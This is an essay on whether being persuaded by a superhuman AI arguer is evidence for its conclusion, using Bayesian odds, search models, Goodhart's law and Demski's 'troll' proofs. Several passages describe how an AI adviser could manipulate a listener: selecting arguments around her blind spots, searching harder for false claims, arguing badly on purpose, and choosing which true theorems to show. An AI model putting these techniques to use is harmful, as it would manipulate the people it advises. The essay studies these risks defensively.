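# Whether being persuaded by a superhuman arguer is evidence that its conclusion is true

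## The case and the concepts needed to judge it

Persuasion occurs when a listener comes to believe a claim because of a case someone made for it, whether or not the case is sound. People usually treat being persuaded as a rough sign of truth. A juror who finds the prosecution convincing takes that as a reason to convict, and this habit works tolerably well as long as false claims are harder to argue for than true ones. A superhuman arguer is an adviser that can argue any side so well that human listeners are convinced and cannot refute it. Whether being persuaded by such an adviser is still evidence of truth is a question in epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief, and also in ethics when the adviser speaks on moral matters. Part of the question goes back to Plato's *Charmides*, where, as Goldman (2001) recalls in *Experts*, Socrates asks whether one man can examine another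 who claims to be a doctor and tell whether he is one.

Suppose Ruth promised her dying father that she would never sell his orchard. Ten years after his death, a buyer wants the land for a clinic that the district needs, and Ruth thinks her promise obliges her to refuse. She discusses it with an AI adviser over several evenings. The adviser argues that a promise is a debt to a person, and that once nobody is left who is owed anything or could feel let down, all that remains is loyalty, which she can honour in other ways. Ruth goes through the argument carefully, raises objections, including one about wills, and gets answers. She returns to the matter after a week away from it and ends up believing that her old view was wrong and that she may sell.

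Then she learns that the adviser could have convinced her of the opposite. It has another argument ready, that the dead can be wronged and that her promise binds her all the more because her father can no longer release her from it. This argument persuades people like Ruth just as reliably. Nobody tells her how the adviser came to argue for the side it did.

### The Zoroastrian book

*On self-deception*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a user called "irrational", describes an older, similar thought experiment. He imagines asking a superintelligent AI for a library of books, one for each major religion and one for atheism. The AI tailors each book so that reading it would very likely make him believe its thesis, accounting for his initial opposition and his knowledge that it is manipulating him. He rolls dice to choose a book and gets the one for Zoroastrianism, an ancient Persian religion.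 He reads it to the end and converts.

Most of the post is an argument between the convert and a sceptical friend. The friend points out that the AI wrote the book to convince him, regardless of whether its thesis is true. The convert says that he allowed for this, because he began with a very low opinion of Zoroastrianism and the evidence overcame it. The friend objects that the book is one-sided. The convert answers that he once read an equally one-sided book on Gödel's theorem, a famous result about the limits of mathematical proof. That book started from its conclusion and argued only in its favour, yet the theorem is true. He adds that some book in the library very probably argues for a true thesis, and he believes he happened to draw it. The friend suggests asking the AI whether the reasoning is sound, but the convert refuses because, according to the book, Ahura Mazda would not like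 it.

Another user, Yvain, replied in the comments that a reader who expects to find the book incredibly compelling whether or not Zoroastrianism is true should not change his belief when he does, because that reaction is no more likely if the religion is true. Yvain allowed for a reader who underestimates the AI, expects a decent case and meets an overwhelming one. That reader will convert, but only because he misjudged the AI. Someone else doubted that human minds can follow the rules of probability while a far cleverer system tries to make them break those rules. That seems right as a prediction about readers, but it gives the convert no better reason for his new faith.

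The post's author later added the condition that the AI must argue validly for every true thesis and use tricks only for false ones. He concluded that nobody can determine, before reading the book, how much it should change a reader's mind. The condition matters less than it seems to. It guarantees an honest book for a true religion, but a reader who cannot tell a valid book from a well-made fake will find both equally convincing, so he is as likely to convert if the religion is false as if it is true.

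### What "convincing" runs together

The convert and his friend are partly talking about different things. The convert is thinking of the argument's content, its premises and the support they give the conclusion, while his friend is thinking of the fact that a book of this sort persuaded him. Ruth's case adds another fact, that this particular adviser asserts the claim.

A person can know an argument's content, the fact that it persuaded someone, or the adviser's assertion of its conclusion without knowing the other two. Suppose Ruth had found the argument about debts and the dead on an unsigned sheet of paper and had not yet made up her mind. She would have only its content. Her brother, who hears only that the adviser changed Ruth's mind, knows that she was persuaded but not what the argument was. A neighbour who asks the adviser for a plain yes or no, and is told "she may sell", has only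 the assertion.

Goldman calls believing by way of content direct argumentative justification. The hearer becomes justified in believing the premises and in thinking that they strongly support the conclusion, and so in believing the conclusion. The arguer's motives then don't matter, which is why the Gödel book is a fair example. Anyone who can follow the proof need not care that its author set out to convince him. A commenter on *On self-deception* defended the convert in this way, using a card example from the philosopher Brandon Fitelson. Learning that a face-down card is black makes it more likely to be the ace of spades, which is certainly an ace, yet the chance that the card is an ace stays at 1 in 13. Turning the card over shows whether it is an ace. Likewise, knowing beforehand that every book in the library will be powerful favours no religion, but reading one of them provides new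 information. The commenter also saw a weakness in the comparison. Turning up the ace of spades rules out every other card, whereas reading the Zoroastrian book gives no reason to think the other books any weaker.

The fact that someone was persuaded is evidence in the way an instrument reading is. Ruth's brother can use it if he thinks good arguments change her mind more readily than bad ones do. Goldman describes a related inference called indirect argumentative justification. A layperson who cannot judge two experts' claims may notice that one rebuts every point while the other rebuts none, and may conclude that the first knows more, since that would best explain the performance. He warns that polish and good coaching can produce a similar performance. With a superhuman arguer, this rival explanation is plausible from the start, because the adviser would have performed as well on the other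 side.

Testimony is someone's assertion taken as a reason to believe, apart from any argument. Goldman attributes to the philosophers Tyler Burge and Richard Foley the view that a bare assertion gives the hearer some reason to accept it even if he knows nothing about the speaker. Goldman himself emphasises how much the hearer's knowledge of the speaker can add to that reason or take away from it. A passer-by who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition deserves more belief if he is a mathematics professor than if he is nine years old. A man calling out the make and colour of passing cars loses his credibility once the listener opens her eyes and sees that he is blindfolded. An adviser that argues either side is in something like a barrister's position, since nobody takes a speech for the defence as a report of what the barrister privately thinks. Whether the adviser's word counts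 for more than such a speech depends on trust in its honesty.

### Odds, likelihood ratios and limited minds

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for changing one's mind on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. In the form that Arbital's *Bayes' rule* sets out, for a claim that is either true or false, it comes to this:

odds after the observation = odds before it × (probability of the observation if the claim is true ÷ probability of the observation if the claim is false)

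The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a dog barks one evening and its owner wonders whether someone is at the door. Out of 50 evenings, there is a visitor on 10 and nobody on 40, so the odds of a visitor start at 1 to 4. The dog barks on 9 of the 10 evenings with a visitor and on 12 of the 40 without. The likelihood ratio is therefore 90% divided by 30%, or 3, and the odds rise to 3 to 4. Counting gives the same answer, because 9 of the 21 evenings with barking had a visitor and 12 did not. Now suppose a more excitable dog also barks on 9 of the 10 evenings with a visitor, but on 36 of the 40 without. The ratio is 1, the odds stay at 1 to 4, and even a loud bark is no evidence of a visitor.

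A high ratio does not by itself make a claim likely. In an illustrative example from MIT course notes, 70% of people with Marfan syndrome, a rare inherited disorder, have a certain eye abnormality, compared with 7% of people without the syndrome. The ratio is 10, but only one person in 15,000 has the syndrome, so the odds that someone with the abnormality has Marfan syndrome are still only about 1 to 1,500. The convert started out thinking Zoroastrianism very improbable, so he needed a ratio far larger than 10. If Yvain is right, the book's success gave him a ratio of 1.

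Being persuaded of a claim is evidence that it is true if true claims persuade more often than false ones argued with equal skill, so that the ratio of their success rates is above 1. Researchers can measure this ratio where they know the answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders succeeded in 82% of first trials when arguing for the true answer and in 60% when arguing for a false one, a ratio of about 1.4. A more skilled arguer may bring that ratio closer to 1.

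The rule is hard to apply to arguments because its textbook form describes a thinker who already sees every consequence of what she believes. An argument from premises she accepts would tell her nothing new. Ruth is a bounded reasoner, a thinker with limited time and computing power who does not see all those consequences, so an argument can teach her something, but a bad one can also mislead her. Goldman likewise sets aside the traditional ideal of a thinker with unlimited logical competence and asks what people can attain under stated limits.

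Boundedness also gives the likelihood ratio a meaning in ethics. If promises to the dead bind, then presumably they could not have failed to, much as a theorem could not have been false, so there is no possible situation in which the claim is false and Ruth believes it anyway. But she does not know whether they bind. She can still consider many claims that look alike to her and ask how often the true ones would persuade her and how often the false ones would.

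### Arguing well and knowing the answer

Here, "superhuman" describes only an arguer's ability to persuade people. Existing AI systems are mildly superhuman in this sense. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several classes of human persuader, including 56 elite competitive debaters who had chosen the issues themselves and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. Listeners rated their agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved listeners by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

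Much of the AI's lead seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A lead of a few points is far from the ability to bring a careful person to either side of a moral question, and an adviser with that ability remains hypothetical. The study also measured only how far people moved towards a given stance, regardless of whether the stance was right.

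Goldman defines an expert on a subject as someone with a substantial body of true beliefs about it, well beyond what most people have, and the skill to reach true answers to new questions in it. He distinguishes a subject's primary questions, which its students chiefly want answered, from its secondary questions, which are about what evidence and arguments exist and what prominent researchers make of them. A person who has mastered only the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense and may be largely wrong about the primary ones. A superhuman arguer must be close to an expert in this weak sense, since it has to know what people can say on each side and how a listener will answer. But it can meet the definition of a superhuman arguer without being right about whether Ruth may sell the orchard.

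A system that reasons well enough to beat champions at argument might well also be right more often than they are. But the adviser's knowledge helps Ruth only if it influenced which side the adviser argued for. A brilliant advocate who takes the first client to arrive may know exactly who is in the right, but the jury can't learn this from her closing speech.

### Why moral questions are the hard case

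In many subjects, a layperson can find out whether an adviser knows the answers by checking its record, without following its arguments. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people today could only guess whether it is true, but anyone outdoors there on the day will be able to see. A forecaster who repeatedly gets such predictions right evidently knows something, even if nobody else can explain how.

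Ruth can't check her conclusion by waiting to see what happens. If she sells the orchard and the clinic goes up, nothing she sees will settle whether the promise still bound her. In Pierson and Gibert's podcast interview *#13 Sarah McGrath*, McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, draws the same contrast. People can check a weather forecast by going outside, and a cobbler by looking at the shoes he makes. But to judge whether the utilitarian Peter Singer or the Kantian Christine Korsgaard is more reliable on ethics, they have to use their own moral judgment, so they have no independent check. Pierson adds that people with poor moral judgment will take those who share their mistakes to be experts, whereas someone with a terrible sense of direction can still find out who has a good one.

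An arguer's qualifications don't settle whether its conclusion is true either. Singer has proposed that moral experts are people who reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the major ethical theories and the relevant facts, and have time to reflect. McGrath replies that philosophy professors who meet all of these conditions disagree on all kinds of moral questions, so some of them must be wrong. A superhuman arguer could meet Singer's conditions as well as any professor, whichever side of the question it argued for.

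McGrath thinks we get some feedback on moral judgments, though less than in other subjects. For example, unrest in a society is some evidence that the society is unjust. If moral theorists had a breakthrough and all came to agree, that might show who the experts were. Suppose also that someone has often disagreed with a friend on moral questions, and more often than not has come to share the friend's view after further reflection, experience or discussion. McGrath suggests that this track record can make it reasonable to think the friend is more likely to be right where they still disagree.

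This is sensible between ordinary friends, but not with Ruth's adviser, because the adviser can persuade her of whichever view it argues for. If she consulted it for years, her record of changes of mind could look the same to her whether the adviser had always been right or always wrong.

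## How the arguer's skill changes what persuasion proves

Ruth's changes of mind are weak evidence of which answer is true, because her adviser can persuade her of either one. Most arguers can't do that. A barrister argues for whoever hires her, but some clients have cases that even she can't make convincing. Her success may therefore be some evidence that her client is right, even if she has no interest in the truth, and the strength of that evidence depends on how skilled she is.

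### The clever arguer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, describes such an arguer in his essay *The Bottom Line*. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and exactly one contains a diamond. Various signs are evidence of which one it is, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. The boxes' owners bid for the services of a clever arguer, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond. He then fills the space above with every sign that favours box B and leaves out the signs that favour box A.

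Yudkowsky argues that the conclusion on the arguer's sheet is evidence only of who paid more. The arguer chose it before he looked at any signs, so nothing he writes above it can change how often such conclusions are true. A curious inquirer instead lists the signs on both boxes first, then writes that box B has an 85% chance of holding the diamond. Different signs would have led her to a different number, so her conclusion is evidence about where the diamond is.

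The arguer's individual points may still count as evidence, since the blue stamp may really be there. In a sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky considers an arguer who says only true things but doesn't say everything he knows. His simplest example is a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with the two biases equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the right conclusion could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

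The arithmetic supports him. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing how they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If he always reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails. If he reports three heads whenever he has at least three, the odds are only about 1.4 to 1 that it favours heads, because even a coin that favours tails would give him at least three 70% of the time. The listener hears the same true sentence in each case, but its value as evidence depends on how the speaker chose what to report.

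The blogger dkl9 (2023) replied in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that convincing cases are hard to make. An arguer with ordinary resources can't make one for many false claims, so when he does make one, the claim is somewhat more likely to be true. dkl9 adds that if people could easily make falsehoods convincing, the wrong things would be convincing us. Yudkowsky himself warns against dismissing an argument just because a clever person made it. His example is that if the cleverest arguer in the world points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime.

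The reply seems right about salesmen and barristers, because there are many false claims they can't make convincing. But the more skilled the arguer, the fewer such claims there are, and the weaker the reply becomes.

### Searching for the best argument

A simple model with hypothetical numbers shows how fast the evidence can disappear. Suppose that every argument for a claim has an apparent strength, which is how strong it looks to the listener. For a false claim, these strengths follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For a true claim, the curve has the same standard deviation but is centred on 1, so arguments for true claims look somewhat better on average. The arguer searches through n candidate arguments and shows the listener only the one that looks strongest. The listener believes the claim if that argument's apparent strength is above 3.

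A single argument for a false claim convinces the listener only if its strength is at least three standard deviations above the average for such arguments, which has a probability of 0.00135, or about 1 in 741. For a true claim, two standard deviations are enough, and the probability rises to 0.02275, or about 1 in 44. When the arguer has only one candidate argument, the likelihood ratio of being persuaded is therefore 0.02275 ÷ 0.00135, or about 17.

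If p is the chance that one candidate convinces her, the chance that at least one of n does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 100 candidates, the probability that the arguer persuades her is 1 − 0.97725¹⁰⁰, or 90%, if the claim is true and 1 − 0.99865¹⁰⁰, or 12.6%, if it is false, so the likelihood ratio falls to 7.1. The table gives the results for more skilled arguers, along with the likelihood ratio when the arguer fails to persuade her.

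| Candidates searched | True claim persuades | False claim persuades | Likelihood ratio of success | Likelihood ratio of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.13% | 17 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 90% | 12.6% | 7.1 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 74% | 1.35 | below one billionth |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.9999% | 1.00 | practically 0 |

This table accommodates both Yudkowsky's view and dkl9's. If an arguer who doesn't care whether his claim is true tries 100 candidate arguments, his success is still fairly good evidence for the claim, but if he tries 10,000, it is essentially no evidence. The number of candidates represents skill in general. It includes only arguments that differ enough for one to work where another fails, so 10,000 rewordings of a single argument might amount to two or three candidates.

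True claims are still easier to argue for at every level of skill. An arguer who keeps searching until an argument meets the listener's standard needs about 44 attempts on average for a true claim and 741 for a false one. The listener could learn a lot from the number of attempts, but she sees only the finished argument. If the arguer can try 741 arguments before she notices a pause, she can't use the delay to judge how many it tried.

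An arguer who knows the answer might also search harder when the claim is false. In *Strategic Costly Sample Selection*, Lauermann and Wolinsky (2025) study a sender who pays for each observation and shows a receiver only the highest. A sender who knows the truth has a reason to collect more observations when it is unfavourable, to match what a favourable truth would have produced. In the argument model, an adviser that tried 100 candidate arguments for each true claim and 10,000 for each false one would succeed 90% of the time when the claim was true and nearly always when it was false. Being persuaded would then count slightly against the claim, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9.

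### What failure to persuade proves

Failure to persuade, unlike success, is stronger evidence when the arguer has more candidate arguments to choose from. An arguer with 1,000 candidates would almost certainly have found a convincing one if the claim were true, so if he fails, the claim is almost certainly false. The listener learns almost nothing when an arguer with only one candidate fails, because that arguer would probably have failed with a true claim too.

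A rule of probability, which Yudkowsky calls conservation of expected evidence, connects the two columns of ratios. His *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states that a person's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs she might hold after an observation, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. If she expects an observation to raise her confidence on average, she should already have raised it. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* adds that a small chance of strong evidence one way must be balanced by a large chance of weak evidence the other way.

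Suppose a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. If an arguer has only one candidate argument, she should expect him to persuade her 1.2% of the time. Her confidence should rise from 50% to 94% if he succeeds and fall to 49.5% if he doesn't. If he tries 1,000 candidates, she should expect him to persuade her 87% of the time. Success should then raise her confidence only to about 57%, while failure should lower it almost to zero. With 10,000 candidates, success is almost certain whether or not the claim is true, so her confidence should stay at 50%.

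Yudkowsky illustrates violations of this rule with the witch trials that Friedrich Spee saw as a confessor. Accusers treated a woman's flight as proof of guilt, but if she stayed, they said the devil had held her back and treated that as proof too. Ruth would make the same mistake if she took the adviser's success as a reason to believe its conclusion but blamed a failure on a bad evening. The adviser's success should make her much more confident in a claim only if its failure would have made her much less confident.

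An arguer's failure to persuade is evidence only if he has finished arguing. In the comments on the essay about filtered evidence, Yudkowsky (2007) says a listener's confidence that box B holds the diamond should start at 50% and rise with each point the clever arguer makes, then drop sharply when he says "Therefore", because she now knows he has nothing more to add. Another commenter imagined lightning killing the arguer just after he announced his conclusion, before he could argue for it. His silence would then not be evidence about the diamond, and the listener should stay at about 50%.

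A third commenter pointed out that a clever arguer might deliberately argue badly for the wrong box. If Ruth knew that listeners treat failure as strong evidence, she would have to ask whether her adviser had meant to succeed. An adviser that wanted her to keep the orchard could make a weak case for selling it.

She would also have to estimate how skilled the arguer is. Suppose she gives a 90% chance that it searches 10,000 candidates and a 10% chance that it searches only 100. A true claim then persuades her with probability 0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.90, or 99%. A false one does so with probability 0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.126, or about 91%. The ratio is about 1.08. Averaging the ratios for the two skill levels, 1.00 and 7.1, weighted by their probabilities, would have given 1.6, which is far too high. The weaker arguer seldom succeeds with a false claim, so being persuaded also makes it more likely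 that she faces the stronger one.

The same uncertainty greatly changes what a failure to persuade shows. The stronger arguer almost never fails, so an adviser that does fail is almost certainly the weaker one, and the ratio is about 0.11. That would lower a claim's probability from 50% to about 10%, still a large drop but far from proof that the claim is false. A listener who can't rule out a mediocre adviser, or one that broke down halfway, should never treat failure as decisive.

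### Assigned and chosen sides

In the model so far, the arguer's side is a given. A debating society might assign it by tossing a coin, and then the side is no evidence of where the diamond is. In the auction, the side depends on the bidding, and Yudkowsky notes that this might make it evidence. Owners may bid more for an advocate because they think there is a better case for their box, or because they fear it is empty. If the owners can't read the signs at all, their bids are no evidence about the diamond.

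An adviser may instead choose its own side. Suppose Ruth's adviser argues for whatever it believes, and is right about such questions 80% of the time. It is then four times as likely to argue that she may sell if that is true as if it is false. If the adviser also searches 10,000 candidate arguments, its success in persuading her adds no evidence, but its choice of side still has a likelihood ratio of 4. The neighbour who asked it for a plain yes or no then has as much evidence as Ruth does after several evenings of argument. If Ruth thinks the adviser is as likely to have tossed a coin to pick its side as to have argued for what it believes, the ratio drops to about 1.9.

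The adviser's choice of side can be informative even if the adviser has no opinion on the question. It might look for arguments on both sides and choose the side with the stronger case. With 10,000 candidates for each side, the best argument it finds has an average strength of about 4.85 for a true claim and 3.85 for a false one. Either would convince Ruth, so she can't tell from being convinced which one she has heard. But an adviser that chose this way would be on the true side about 99% of the time, compared with 76% if it had only one candidate for each side. In this model, skill can make an adviser's choice of side more informative and its success in persuading less informative.

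The adviser might choose its side on other grounds. If it argues for whatever Ruth seems to want to hear, its choice is evidence about her, or about who is paying if the buyer is paying for it. These advisers could all give her the same arguments and leave her equally convinced. Once she learns that the adviser could have persuaded her of the opposite, her being persuaded is no longer evidence for its conclusion, but she still hasn't learned how it chose its side.

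### When a measure becomes a target

The gap between a best argument and a typical one is a case of the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006, *The optimizer's curse*) show that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In one of their examples, reproduced in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. In the argument model, the best of 100 arguments for a false claim averages 2.5, although a typical one is at 0. A listener who reads the best argument as if it were typical makes the error that Smith and Winkler describe.

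If Ruth knows that her adviser searches 10,000 candidates, she can allow for the inflation by setting her bar well above 3. At a bar of 4.3, the adviser would persuade her of 99% of true claims and only 8% of false ones, a ratio of 12. An arguer with only one candidate would help her much less. She would need a bar of about 1.4 to accept only 8% of false claims, and she would then accept just 35% of true ones.

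*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. An evaluator sees only the highest of k observations, knows k, and adjusts her standard to match. When the errors follow a normal curve, she makes better decisions as k grows, and in the limit she learns the truth. This happens because a normal curve has thin tails, meaning that extreme values become rare very quickly, so the best of a great many draws varies little. The best arguments for true and false claims stay one unit apart while their spread shrinks to about 0.3. When the errors have a fatter tail, such as those that follow an exponential curve, the spread doesn't shrink like this, and the evaluator does worse as k grows.

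So the evidence in the table disappears because the bar stays at 3 while the arguer improves, not because of search alone. This seriously qualifies the model, but it helps Ruth less than it might seem, because she would have to know roughly how hard the adviser searches. An earlier version of the paper, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Strategic Sample Selection* (2018), finds that uncertainty about k tends to hurt the evaluator, though she can still do better than with an observation picked at random. People may also fail to adjust as the theory recommends. *Persuasion Bias in Science*, an experiment based on an earlier model by the same economists, found that evaluators departed significantly from the model's predictions, while researchers always gained from the ability to manipulate the sample.

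Ruth would also need to tell an argument at 3.85 from one at 4.85. If every argument above 3 seems unanswerable to her, she can't set a higher bar. This is the hard case, because if she could set a higher bar and keep to it, the adviser would rarely persuade her of anything false, and so would no longer be a superhuman arguer to her.

Goodhart's law is a more general version of this problem. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". How convincing an argument seems is a fairly good measure of how well it supports its conclusion, until someone starts producing arguments in order to seem convincing.

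How badly the measure fails depends on how its errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat a measure as the true goal plus an independent error. If the errors are normally distributed, selecting for ever higher scores weakens the correlation between measure and goal only very slowly. If the errors have much fatter tails, the correlation can turn negative among the top scores, so further selection does harm. For such errors, they suggest that even a measure with a 0.99 correlation with the goal may be unsafe for selecting fewer than the top 14% of options.

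Something similar happens in the argument model if arguments for false claims vary more than arguments for true ones, as they might, since someone defending a falsehood can make things up. If the spread for false claims is 2 instead of 1, a single candidate argument persuades the listener of a false claim 6.7% of the time and of a true one 2.3% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 0.34, so a listener who knew this would treat an exceptionally convincing argument as a reason to doubt the claim.

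Writers on Goodhart's law distinguish several ways a measure can fail. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats imperfect correlation as the easiest to deal with, because Bayes' rule can be used to correct for it. Raising the bar to 4.3 is one such correction. A harder problem arises when whoever is being measured manipulates the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied AI systems trained against an imperfect automatic grader, did not examine this adversarial case because its models weren't capable enough to attempt such manipulation.

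An adviser that studies Ruth over several evenings is closer to the adversarial case. It can learn which mistakes she overlooks and build an argument around them, rather than choosing from 10,000 random candidates. Her correction for a random search would be too small, and she might not be able to work out a better one.

### If bad arguments have a ceiling

The normal curve has no upper end, so in the model a long enough search finds an argument of any apparent strength for any claim. Arguments for real false claims may have a limit. Suppose none can look stronger than 2.5, which is below Ruth's bar of 3. An adviser that searches 1,000 candidates, or a million, will then persuade her of true claims nearly every time and never of false ones. Her being persuaded would prove the claim true, however long the adviser had searched. More search would make failure to persuade her better evidence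 against a claim, because true claims would fail less often. A limit of 3.5 would not help while her bar stayed at 3, but she could raise the bar to 3.5 and get the same result.

Ceilings help even if only some false claims have them. If half of all false claims have a ceiling below her bar, and true claims have none, the likelihood ratio of being persuaded can't fall below 2 however skilled the adviser becomes. A false mathematical statement has a ceiling if the listener insists on a machine-checkable proof. So does the claim that it is dark outside, if she is standing at a window at noon. A commenter on *The Bottom Line* thought that a clever arguer couldn't sabotage machine-checkable proofs, and that the sciences could in principle achieve something similar if onlookers could verify the experiments. The commenter offered no answer for what they called "squishier topics".

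Experiments with stronger persuaders could help to detect ceilings. In the earlier experiment, AI persuaders did better with true answers than with false ones. There might have been a ceiling on some of the false answers, or the persuaders might just not have searched very far for arguments. As persuaders got stronger, their success rate with false answers would level off below their rate with true ones if there were a ceiling, and the two rates would meet if there weren't.

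Moral convictions can also put a ceiling on how persuasive an argument is. Even a clever argument that Ruth may poison her neighbour's well would probably never convince her, because she is surer that this is wrong than she could be of any premise, but she hardly needs an adviser on that question. The same kind of certainty also shuts out true claims. A slaveholder who was certain that slavery was natural would have resisted even the best arguments against it, and his resistance was no evidence that those arguments were bad. Ruth's being persuaded is evidence that a claim is true only if the ceiling applies to false claims more often than to true ones. There is no sign of such a ceiling on the orchard question, since the adviser has a convincing argument ready for each side.

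## Why a limited listener cannot simply check the argument

Ruth might naturally reply that she doesn't need to know how hard her adviser searched or why it took the side it did, because she has the argument in front of her. A good argument, like the proof in the Gödel book, supports its conclusion no matter who made it.

Yudkowsky puts this reply in terms of probability in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. True claims tend to have good arguments for them, and good arguments tend to convince experts. Someone who knows only that an expert believes a claim can therefore infer that there are probably good arguments for it, and so that it is probably true. But someone who fully knows the argument learns very little more from the expert's opinion. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent make equally good technical cases for a claim about rocks, and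 their references check out, the geologist's word is at most slightly stronger evidence.

Yudkowsky adds that the listener must be able to understand the technical arguments, because "otherwise they're just impressive noises". He also thinks some reliance on authority always remains, since a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence.

Ruth understands every sentence her adviser says, so she seems to meet the first condition. But the reply requires her to know how good the argument is, and she knows only how good it seems to her. The adviser can directly influence how good it seems by choosing what to show her.

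### Learning from consequences

The ideal thinker of textbook Bayesian theory is logically omniscient, meaning she is certain of every logical truth and never more confident of a claim than of anything that follows from it. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, argues that limited reasoners can fall short of this without being irrational. His example is a student who has just learned to use truth tables and is checking whether the formula (((p → q) → p) → p) is always true. It is, but she can reasonably be unsure when she starts her table and become more confident as she completes each of the four rows.

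Discovering what follows from a theory can also be evidence about the world. Einstein already knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit when he was working on his equations for gravity. Finding out that the equations entailed the anomaly could still make him more confident in them, even without a new observation.

Whoever chooses which consequences to show a bounded reasoner has some power over what she believes. Pettigrew explains why she should still want to learn more logic, using a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good that someone about to make a decision should expect free information to leave her choice at least as good as before. The theorem assumes that she will learn the answer to a question fixed in advance, whatever the answer is. If an adviser looks at the answers first and then decides which ones to mention, the theorem applies only if the reasoner also takes the adviser's selection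 into account.

### How true statements can push belief either way

Abram Demski, who studies how bounded reasoners should handle logic, showed how far this power can go. He imagines a mathematician who has a probability for every sentence of arithmetic and updates by Bayes' rule whenever someone proves a theorem to her. She satisfies three conditions:

- A computer program could calculate her probabilities.
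- Her probabilities are coherent, at least as far as the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if" goes.
- She gives no theorem a probability of zero.

Demski calls the person who chooses the theorems a troll. The troll never lies, but he can make the listener almost certain that a claim is true, or almost certain that it is false, as long as nobody has yet proved or refuted it.

The simplest proof, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, starts from an undecided claim x. There must be some theorem t that the mathematician thinks is at most 50% likely if x is true. Otherwise, a program could separate all the provable sentences from all the refutable ones by checking whether her probability for each, given x, was above 50%. Logicians have proved that no program can do this.

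The troll now proves to her that x implies t. This is true for a trivial reason. Since t is a theorem, every claim implies it. But she doesn't know that t is a theorem, so she learns only that x can't be true while t is false. That possibility made up at least half of x's probability, and she has to give it up. She gives up nothing on the other side, because "x implies t" rules out no possibility in which x is false. So:

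new odds of x = P(x and t) ÷ P(not x) ≤ ½ × old odds of x

Suppose she starts out thinking that x has a 50% chance of being true, and that t has a 50% chance if x is. She then gives a 25% chance to x with t and 25% to x without t. Learning that x implies t rules out the second case, which leaves 25% for x against 50% for its denial, so the odds of x fall from even to 1 to 2. The troll then repeats this with another theorem that she thinks improbable given x. Each theorem at least halves the odds, so after ten they are 1 to 1,024 or lower.

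The arguer can raise the listener's confidence in a claim x by proving that if x is false, then certain theorems hold that she would consider improbable in that case. Each proof at least doubles her odds on x, so twenty of them can move those odds from 1 to 1,024 to at least 1,024 to 1. He can then lower them again.

Everything the troll proves is true, but he leaves out that the denial of x also implies t. If the mathematician thought t was 50% likely whether or not x was true, learning this would return her odds on x to even.

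Her reaction to each theorem is also sensible. The axiom of choice, a principle used throughout modern mathematics, implies that a solid ball can be divided into a few pieces that fit together into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns this may reasonably become less confident in the axiom. The troll exploits the good habit of doubting a claim after learning that it has strange consequences.

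Demski later showed that when arithmetic can neither prove nor refute a claim, the troll can work through all his theorems in a predictable order instead of choosing them cleverly. Even a mathematician with far more computing power can't protect herself by predicting what comes next. She is safe only from theorems she has already proved. Demski worried less about trolls than about reasoners who mislead themselves, because the order in which a mathematician happens to find her own proofs could have the same effect.

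### Eisenstat's repair

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* explains Sam Eisenstat's way of limiting the troll's power. Eisenstat's mathematician gives every sentence a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. She imagines a speaker who announces sentences one at a time, choosing each at random according to its weight and skipping any that would contradict earlier ones in simple propositional logic. Her probability for a sentence is the chance that it appears somewhere in the sequence. When the speaker announces a theorem, she updates both on its truth and on the fact that it came next.

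The speaker could still announce x next, no matter how many damaging consequences of x the troll has proved, so the probability of x can't fall below its weight. The speaker could also announce the denial of x next, so the probability of x can't rise above 1 minus the denial's weight. Eisenstat's mathematician also eventually settles on stable probabilities, which depend on which sentences the speaker ever announces but not on their order.

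The bounds can be very close to 0 and 1. Since the weights add up to 1, fewer than 100 sentences can have a weight of 1% or more. If a claim and its denial each have a weight of one in a million, the bounds allow any probability from 0.0001% to 99.9999%. A listener could give large weights to a few questions that matter to her, but that would leave less for everything else.

### Modelling the speaker

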